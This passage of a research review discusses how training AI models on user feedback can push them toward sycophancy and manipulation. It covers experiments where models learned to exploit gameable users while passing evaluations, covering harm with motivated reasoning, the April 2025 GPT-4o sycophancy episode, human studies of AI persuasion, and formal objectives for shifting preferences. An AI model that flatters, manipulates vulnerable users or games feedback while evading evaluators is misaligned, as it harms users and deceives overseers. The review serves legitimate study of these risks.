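| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
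| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained one, because nothing in the tests resembled a gullible user's profile. The safety data made the therapy model look better than it had before training, but did not much improve its behavior with the users it had learned to exploit. The researchers found that a language model could spot the overt harm if it read conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators don't normally have access to such conversations.

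Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy model to write out private reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers made that as hard as possible to argue. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. They used an extreme prompt that told the model to keep questioning its own motives, because milder prompts produced only vague claims about the user's benefit. Looking for stated bad intentions would therefore usually have failed to detect feedback gaming.

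### What the simulation leaves out

All the users in this experiment were language models following instructions, and a real booking tool doesn't fail every time. The advice setting comes closest to showing that a model learns to change people, but it is also the least realistic, because Williams and colleagues made the harmful action reliably pleasant. They argue that the targeting result means the action doesn't have to please most people, since a model might learn to identify the few who would enjoy it at first and encourage only them. That is plausible, but they tested targeting only in therapy talk.

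The simulated ratings are also unusually informative. Every conversation gets a score, and the most extreme scores become the labels. Real users can ignore the rating buttons, and those who press them may differ from those who don't. A company would have fewer and noisier ratings from its most vulnerable users, although it would have far more users.

The conversations were also short. The researchers tried optimising over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiment does not show whether a model would learn to reshape a user's preferences over many conversations, as the simulated recommenders learned to do over a session.

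Williams and colleagues didn't test on real users because repeated deployment would have been very expensive and possibly unethical. Instead, they cite the finding that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on the platforms of Replika and Chai Research, which are among the few publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

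### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented real case in which user ratings may have made a model worse. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

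OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the model's overly supportive but disingenuous answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. It presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, adds that the GPT‑4o update introduced an additional reward signal based on those ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. It also reports that, beyond flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

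OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. According to its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 7 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 5 and 8. If the user ratings have a tenth of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the user ratings have three tenths, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The flattering answer wins whenever the user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight, even though both signals' scores stay the same.

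Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It adds that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode therefore supports the claim that user ratings can push a model towards agreement, but it doesn't show how much they did so here.

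The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users, using measures that included thumbs ratings and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like the new model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

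Such tests should catch a model that flatters everyone but, judging by the scores from Williams's experiment, may miss one that flatters only a few users. The GPT-4o problem became obvious within days because so many people saw it, and a model that behaved badly with a small minority would draw fewer complaints.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with behaviour that users come to regret, such as a false booking confirmation, since their ratings would fall once they found out. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also increases the reward for changing people, as it did when the two-day total favoured frozen pizza over stew. High long-term satisfaction doesn't show whether the assistant has served someone well or taught them to be satisfied.

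### How developers now use the signal

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, responded to the company's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. His comment appears in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions. Developers have since reached different conclusions about using this data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in production, tests two models of user behaviour. One predicts a thumbs up and the other predicts whether the user will continue the conversation. Both agreed closely with the ordinary reward model about which versions were better, but after an experiment failed, the developers judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after a final concrete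 answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, which reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had described. The share of positive ratings also varied with the activity, so a predictor could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, for example, instead of judging how good the reply was. The predictor also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

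Several of these are errors in reading the signal and would occur even if no user were gameable. The developers now use the predictors only as extra scores when ranking several candidate answers. This limits the pressure on the model but probably doesn't remove it, because imitating the best-rated conversations was enough to produce harmful behaviour in Williams's earlier method. In *CharacterFlywheel*, though, user signals are only part of the ranking.

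*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed video recommender, argues that direct user signals reflect real preferences and so leave less room than a reward model for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. In a live test, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with the reward model. Removing the reward model removes its errors, but it doesn't protect against a system that exploits the users themselves, and watch time, like other measures of engagement, can't show whether this is happening.

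*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and proposes training assistants on ordinary conversations, using each user's long-term history and written replies. A written correction gives the developer more information than a thumbs up or down because the user can explain what was wrong. The method outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results user by user. Their experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but they expect major gains from a loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own users. Fixed data can still contain ratings from gameable people, but it prevents the model from trying out new ways to please and learning which users respond. The model in Williams's experiment learned to treat Mateo differently depending on his profile through this kind of trial and error.

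## Whether talking to AI systems changes people's beliefs and wants

The simulated users in Williams's experiment changed their behaviour because the researchers had programmed them to, so the experiment can't show whether real people change. Some studies of real people measure a belief, such as which rule produced a set of numbers. Others measure an attitude, such as how strongly someone supports a policy, or an intention, such as whether they plan to apologise to a friend. A lasting preference is the closest match to the θ of an assistance game, but it is the hardest to measure, because researchers have to come back after the conversation and ask again.

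### Conversations designed to persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much an AI can change people's views when instructed to. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Relative to the control group, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points.

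The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. If raters in RLHF are like these participants, their approval would reward a model for making more claims and do little to discourage false ones.

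Conversations with the AI also changed behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the attitude experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's remaining effect on attitudes is small, but it came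 from a single short conversation, and an assistant that someone uses every day could renew the effect before it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, though they suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

AI persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this paper, along with a study in which an AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs.

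### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophantic advice supports the opinion a person already has instead of persuading them of a new one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such advice affects people in personal conflicts. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

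Two experiments followed. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI:

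| What participants rated afterwards | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

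The researchers suggest that sycophantic advice narrows people's attention, since the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

Both advisers took a side, so the experiments can't show how much of each gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other party no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other party's perspective. Cheng measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of Cheng's gap may have come from the critical adviser.

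Immediately after the conversation, Cheng and colleagues measured participants' judgement about one episode and their intention to act on it. They then told participants that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment. It is unknown whether anyone went on to apologise, or would have done so without this explanation.

### Becoming more certain without learning anything

A sycophantic chatbot can make someone surer of a mistaken belief even if they reason perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They tell a chatbot their current guess, h\*, and ask for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would return an example drawn from the world, but a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), the distribution of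 examples expected if the guess were right. The user treats this example as independent evidence.

Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They think it equally likely that the rule allows any three even numbers or only even numbers that go up in twos. Among even numbers up to 20, the first rule allows 1,000 sequences and the second allows 8. They guess the second, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If they assume that the chatbot picked at random from the sequences the rule allows, this example is 125 times as likely under their guess as under the other rule, so the odds in favour of their guess rise from 1:1 to 125:1. Another such example raises them to 15,625:1. If the true rule is any three even numbers, a random example would have contradicted the guess more than 99% of the time.

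Batista and Griffiths also work out what happens across many users. If users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, then

E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

where d₁ is the chatbot's example. The average belief after the example is the same as before it, by the same arithmetic that kept the drinks assistant's average belief at p. For the assistant, this was a safeguard against bias. Here it means that users as a group learn nothing about the true rule, while each of them grows more certain. The result depends on users not knowing how the chatbot chooses its examples. A user who knew would discount them, just as the assistant learned nothing from a choice of coffee when it had hidden the tea.

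In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each example, participants stated a guess and how confident they were in it. When the chatbot gave random examples of the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. With an unmodified version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as with a version told to confirm their guesses (8.4%). The unmodified version also raised people's confidence about as much as a version instructed to be sycophantic did.

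The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the task, and the belief being tested was about a number puzzle. Participants who saw random examples were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so the comparison of confidence is less reliable than the comparison of discovery. Still, in this experiment an AI helped people reason better when its examples did not depend on what they already thought.

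Agreement seems to matter less when people discuss opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different instructions and one with none. One group of 200 people discussed three policy proposals with one of these versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on two emails they had written. The first column of the table comes from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer.

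| Version of the model | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions in which the participant's opinion changed | Discussions in which their confidence fell | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

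Participants rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the others on a five-point scale, and about half a point lower for satisfaction. Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions, but people who talked to the objective version moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals than those who talked to the unmodified one. The emails improved with every version, and their final quality didn't differ detectably. The study had no group without an AI, so some of the changed opinions and better emails might have come from thinking or writing for longer.

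Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed modest effects. They discuss a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations about politics did make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed warmth and agreement together, so the objective version's blunter tone may explain some of its low ratings.

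### Several weeks of use

All these effects come from single sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group had no AI. Most participants still preferred to take a personal problem to friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. That difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by convention. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7.

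The two groups showed no detectable difference in how much time they spent with others, how well understood they felt by them, or how humble they were about their own views. The researchers therefore think the sycophantic AI changed how people saw their relationships more than how they behaved in them. One possible reason is that the sycophantic group came to feel nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. They rated those people only 0.13 points higher than the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

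Of the studies here, this trial comes closest to showing a change in a want, namely whom people would like to turn to for advice. The shift appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, but the trial did not measure whether it continued after the conversations ended. The trial also recorded what people said they were inclined to do, not whom they actually consulted about their next problem.

Two trials measured the social effects of daily chatbot use, but only one compared chatbot users with people doing something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks,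 but the difference had disappeared by day 21. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people through four weeks of daily use. They ended the study less lonely, but they also socialised less with real people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

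### Real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that people had for their own reasons, whereas in a trial the researchers decide what people talk about and for how long. They used Claude models to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

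Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Where the AI risked distorting beliefs, it usually did so by validating what the user already suspected and rarely by inventing anything. Users tended to ask for the validation, build on it and come back with a larger claim.

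In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and then regretted it, with reactions such as "It wasn't me." The team found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements.

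Sharma and colleagues point out that these figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly. Regret is also a poor guide to distorted beliefs, since most people who adopted one kept believing it. But a transcript can't show what someone would have believed without the AI, and a person who arrives convinced that they are under surveillance might have stayed convinced anyway. The automatic ratings also fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose match on a four-level scale.

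### From users' ratings back to training

Much of this evidence suggests that people reward the behaviour that affects them. Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic adviser higher and were more willing to return to it. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. On Claude.ai, users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

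A developer that trains on such ratings will push its model towards the same behaviour, as may have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. A separate reward model doesn't reliably prevent this. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Cheng and colleagues add that market incentives can also reinforce the behaviour, because a company has little reason to remove something that brings users back.

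In Naveed and Fain's study, neither sycophantic version earned higher ratings than the unmodified model, which was already agreeable. Training on ratings might therefore do more to preserve models' current agreeableness than to increase it.

As with paid raters, flattery can raise these ratings without changing the user, so there is an incentive to change people only if influence also raises later ratings. Ibrahim's trial offers a little evidence that it does. Over the three weeks, participants felt increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The increase was small, and mood after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. If real ratings behave the same way, a model trained on weeks of feedback would gain much more from flattering people in each conversation than from changing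 them over time.

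## Formal objectives for preferences that change

If a system can change a person's preferences, its designers have to decide whether to judge its behaviour by the preferences the person had before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues make this decision explicit in their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ. They compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards influence they find objectionable in some simple case or rules out nearly everything.

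### When no policy suits every version of a person

Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when one version of the person, θ, scores every step, including the steps at which the person is in some other state:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher EU_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could come to have under some policy. An ordinary MDP can't be ambiguous in this way because it has only one reward function.

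The main example concerns Bob, whom an AI system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone for a step returns him to his natural state. The numbers stand for the scores that a reward-learning method would record if it questioned Bob in each state:

| Who is scoring | System shows conspiracies | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
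| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while the believer always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. The best policy for each is the worst for the other, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

### Eight ways to score the same events

In the table below, r_t(θ) is the score that the person would give to what happens at step t if they were in state θ. Their actual state is θ_t at step t, θ_0 at the start and θ_H at the end. "Inaction" is the policy of always doing nothing.

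| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[ Σ_t r_t(θ_t) ] | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It often pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | E[ Σ_t r_t(θ_H) ] | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections don't count, so any change that produces a more generous judge pays |
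| Initial reward | E[ Σ_t r_t(θ_0) ] | If later preferences don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | It can lock people in, push them away from θ_0 and leave them miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) r_t(θ) ] | People can change as they would have done anyway | It gives up on helping people improve on that course and can still reward influence |
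| Constrained real-time reward | E[ Σ_t r_t(θ_t) ], using only policies under which θ evolves as it would under inaction | It forbids influence, then pleases the person moment by moment | It may permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | E[ r_t(θ_t) ], one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
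| Privileged reward | E[ Σ_t r_t(θ\*) ], with θ\* chosen by the designers | If one version of the person is right, that version should judge | Someone has to choose θ\*, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: a policy that every version rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | It leaves no version of the person worse off than inaction would | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

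Several of these objectives have counterparts in practice. Training recommenders with reinforcement learning resembles optimising real-time reward, and standard RLHF resembles optimising final or myopic reward. Natural-shifts reward resembles the path-specific objective and one part of the penalty in Carroll's earlier recommender study. The best-known candidate for θ\* is a person's idealised self, as in AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

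Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system has three steps. If it shows him conspiracies at every step, he experiences the first in his natural state and the other two as a believer.

| Objective | Conspiracies at every step | Doing nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Convert Bob |
| Final reward | 300 | 30 | Convert Bob |
| Initial reward | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
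| Natural-shifts reward | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Forbidden | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | −100 at the first step | 10 at the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob chosen | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward, believer chosen | 300 | −300 | Convert Bob |
| ParetoUD | Fails, because natural Bob scores it −300 against 30 | Passes | Do nothing |

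Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields less total reward than leaving him unconverted over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, that influence always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon if the system can keep the changed person more satisfied on average. Final reward favours conversion even over a single step, because Bob, once converted, scores that step 100.

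A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer. This assumes that rewards can be added up over time and that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. One might answer that natural Bob should have scored conversion far below −100, in proportion to how long it would last. But then the believer could raise his own scores, and the two would keep giving more extreme scores to outweigh each other.

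Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person rejects. Suppose doing nothing earns 5 from someone in their original state and 25 from the same person once changed, while influencing them earns 0 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points at every step. Yet over three steps, the best policy influences the person twice and then stops, earning 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 against 15 for inaction throughout, because the changed person gives higher rewards for both actions. Carroll and colleagues side with the person, because it seems wrong to overrule a preference that all the versions share, though they admit that the example could instead be a reason to doubt that such agreement settles what to do.

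Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, but a different answer can seem right. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge 100 and no nudge −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, although others would call the nudge paternalistic. Any objective calculated from the rewards and transitions alone must give the same answer for both. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could include whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could collect all that information in practice.

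### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, showing him conspiracies for three steps scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. If he then recovers by chance, the system still does best by converting him again, because every step is scored by the preferences he had as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this problem reward lock-in. They borrow the term from discussions of whole societies whose values advanced AI might make permanent, and apply it to one person interacting with a system.

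Lock-in can also mean preventing someone from discovering a new interest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing a cooking game together, where the person can put onions in a pot or deliver finished dishes. Each dish takes three onions and one delivery, and doing either task makes the person enjoy it more. Suppose the person begins by enjoying only deliveries. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to block them from the onions, because someone who came to enjoy adding onions would make fewer deliveries. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to enjoy adding onions, because each dish then gives them three enjoyable actions instead of one.

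A system that replanned at every step using Bob's current preferences would not draw him back into conspiracy theories after he had recovered. As with periodic retraining, though, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories while he still believed them.

Scoring by initial preferences can still give an AI system a reason to move a person away from them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

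The initial reward objective scores every step by the preferences Derek had when he was ambitious, including the steps after he has become an unhappy poet. The best policy therefore talks him into poetry and keeps encouraging him, although he now rates each step −10. His initial preferences favour an outcome that destroys them, so the assistant moves him away from those preferences by serving them. The numbers in the example can be changed to make him arbitrarily unhappy without changing the best policy.

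Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so his ambitious preferences determine the whole score. Under myopic reward, the assistant also pushes him into poetry, since the first step satisfies his current preferences. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition has returned by the time he gives his evaluation. Under real-time reward, which gave a bad result for Bob, the assistant leaves Derek alone because the score includes how unhappy he would be as a poet.

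Carroll and colleagues rate encouraging Derek as undesirable, though they say readers may object to their ratings. Someone who thinks a great ambition can matter more than comfort might want the assistant to encourage him. Either way, the example's main point is that ignoring changes in a person's preferences gives a system no incentive to avoid causing them.

Clickbait is a more everyday case with the same structure. It pleases readers at first and then leaves them disillusioned with the site. Under both initial and natural-shifts reward, the optimal policy is to keep serving clickbait, because both use the preferences of a reader who hasn't yet grown tired of it.

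### Requiring every version to agree

ParetoUD, the proposal that Carroll and colleagues add at the end of their comparison, doesn't require designers to choose a version of the person. It combines two conditions. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π_noop is the inaction policy. Inaction always meets this condition because it is as good as itself, so selecting a better policy, where one exists, requires a further condition. Among the policies that meet the first condition, a policy is Pareto efficient if no other is at least as good for every version and strictly better for at least one.

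The approach allows influence as long as no version of the person would have preferred no influence. Allowing influence matters for systems such as tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. Under each of the other seven objectives, the best policy can be one that some version of the person rates as worse than inaction.

The price is that each version has a veto. If the system shows Bob conspiracies at k of H steps, natural Bob's total is

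10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

Inaction gives him 10H, so any k above zero fails. This would hold even if the believer scored the same policy at a million, because under this condition one version's gain can't offset another's loss. The same calculation applies to Diana, so her trainer may never nudge her. The system can act only where the versions disagree less sharply.

Carroll and colleagues worked through five toy examples and judged the best policy under each objective. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD produced no result that they rated undesirable. The best policy is inaction in all five examples under the first objective and in four under the second, if serving ordinary news counts as inaction for the clickbait site. They suggest that where inaction is the only acceptable policy, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

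The exception shows that requiring agreement among versions of a person can also permit too much. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This policy is optimal under ParetoUD, so no version of him rates it below inaction. But he rates his days −5 once he is anxious, down from −1 before. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

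Part of the problem is that each version of a person in a DR-MDP can evaluate events but not which version the person becomes. The model therefore can't represent a preference to worry less, or to have been persuaded honestly. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

### Objections to the framework

An MDP's state can include anything, so a modeller could put θ into it and write a single reward function that depends on θ. Carroll and colleagues answer the objection that the whole problem comes from a poor choice of state by arguing that someone must still decide how the reward depends on θ. The obvious choice is to score each step by the person's current θ, but this is real-time reward, under which the system converts Bob. If the modeller doesn't choose, the original question remains.

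The objection is mathematically correct. For any objective that assigns a value to a whole course of events, there is provably an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Its state records everything that has happened so far, including every past θ, and it gives a single reward at the end, equal to the value of the whole course of events. But a modeller can write down that reward only after choosing one of the eight objectives or inventing a ninth, so the conversion can't help with that choice.

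Inaction is also hard to define. A recommender has to show something, and a blank page is a strange baseline. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranked by users' votes would probably show it, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They defend the concept as useful for analysis and argue for extra caution about influence when the baseline is hard to define.

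That reply is weaker for design than for analysis, because the choice of baseline can determine the answer. Suppose Bob's platform already shows conspiracies by default and a modeller takes this as the status quo. The believer scores the status quo 100 at every step, the maximum, so he would veto any policy that ever stopped showing them. ParetoUD would then require the platform to keep showing them. Natural Bob could not overrule the believer, because he too can only reject departures from the baseline.

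A further objection is that nobody knows which cognitive states a person could reach, or what would move them there. Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of both, but they sketch how one might learn them by grouping people who share a cognitive state, fitting one reward function to each group, and using records of many people to estimate how such states change. This requires identifying each person's state, and it assumes that the same experiences change different people in the same way. The closest work they know of is the recommender study with simulated users, which inferred preferences from users' histories.

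They argue that this gap strengthens their conclusion, because choosing among versions of a person remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. That holds for their argument, which needs only examples in which each objective fails, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to apply ParetoUD, since a version missing from the model has no veto. Even a complete list of reachable states wouldn't be enough if people aspire to become someone they can't yet be. Adding these ideal selves would give them vetoes too, which would make the desirability condition harder to meet. Somebody would also have to decide which ideals count.

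### Constructive Alignment

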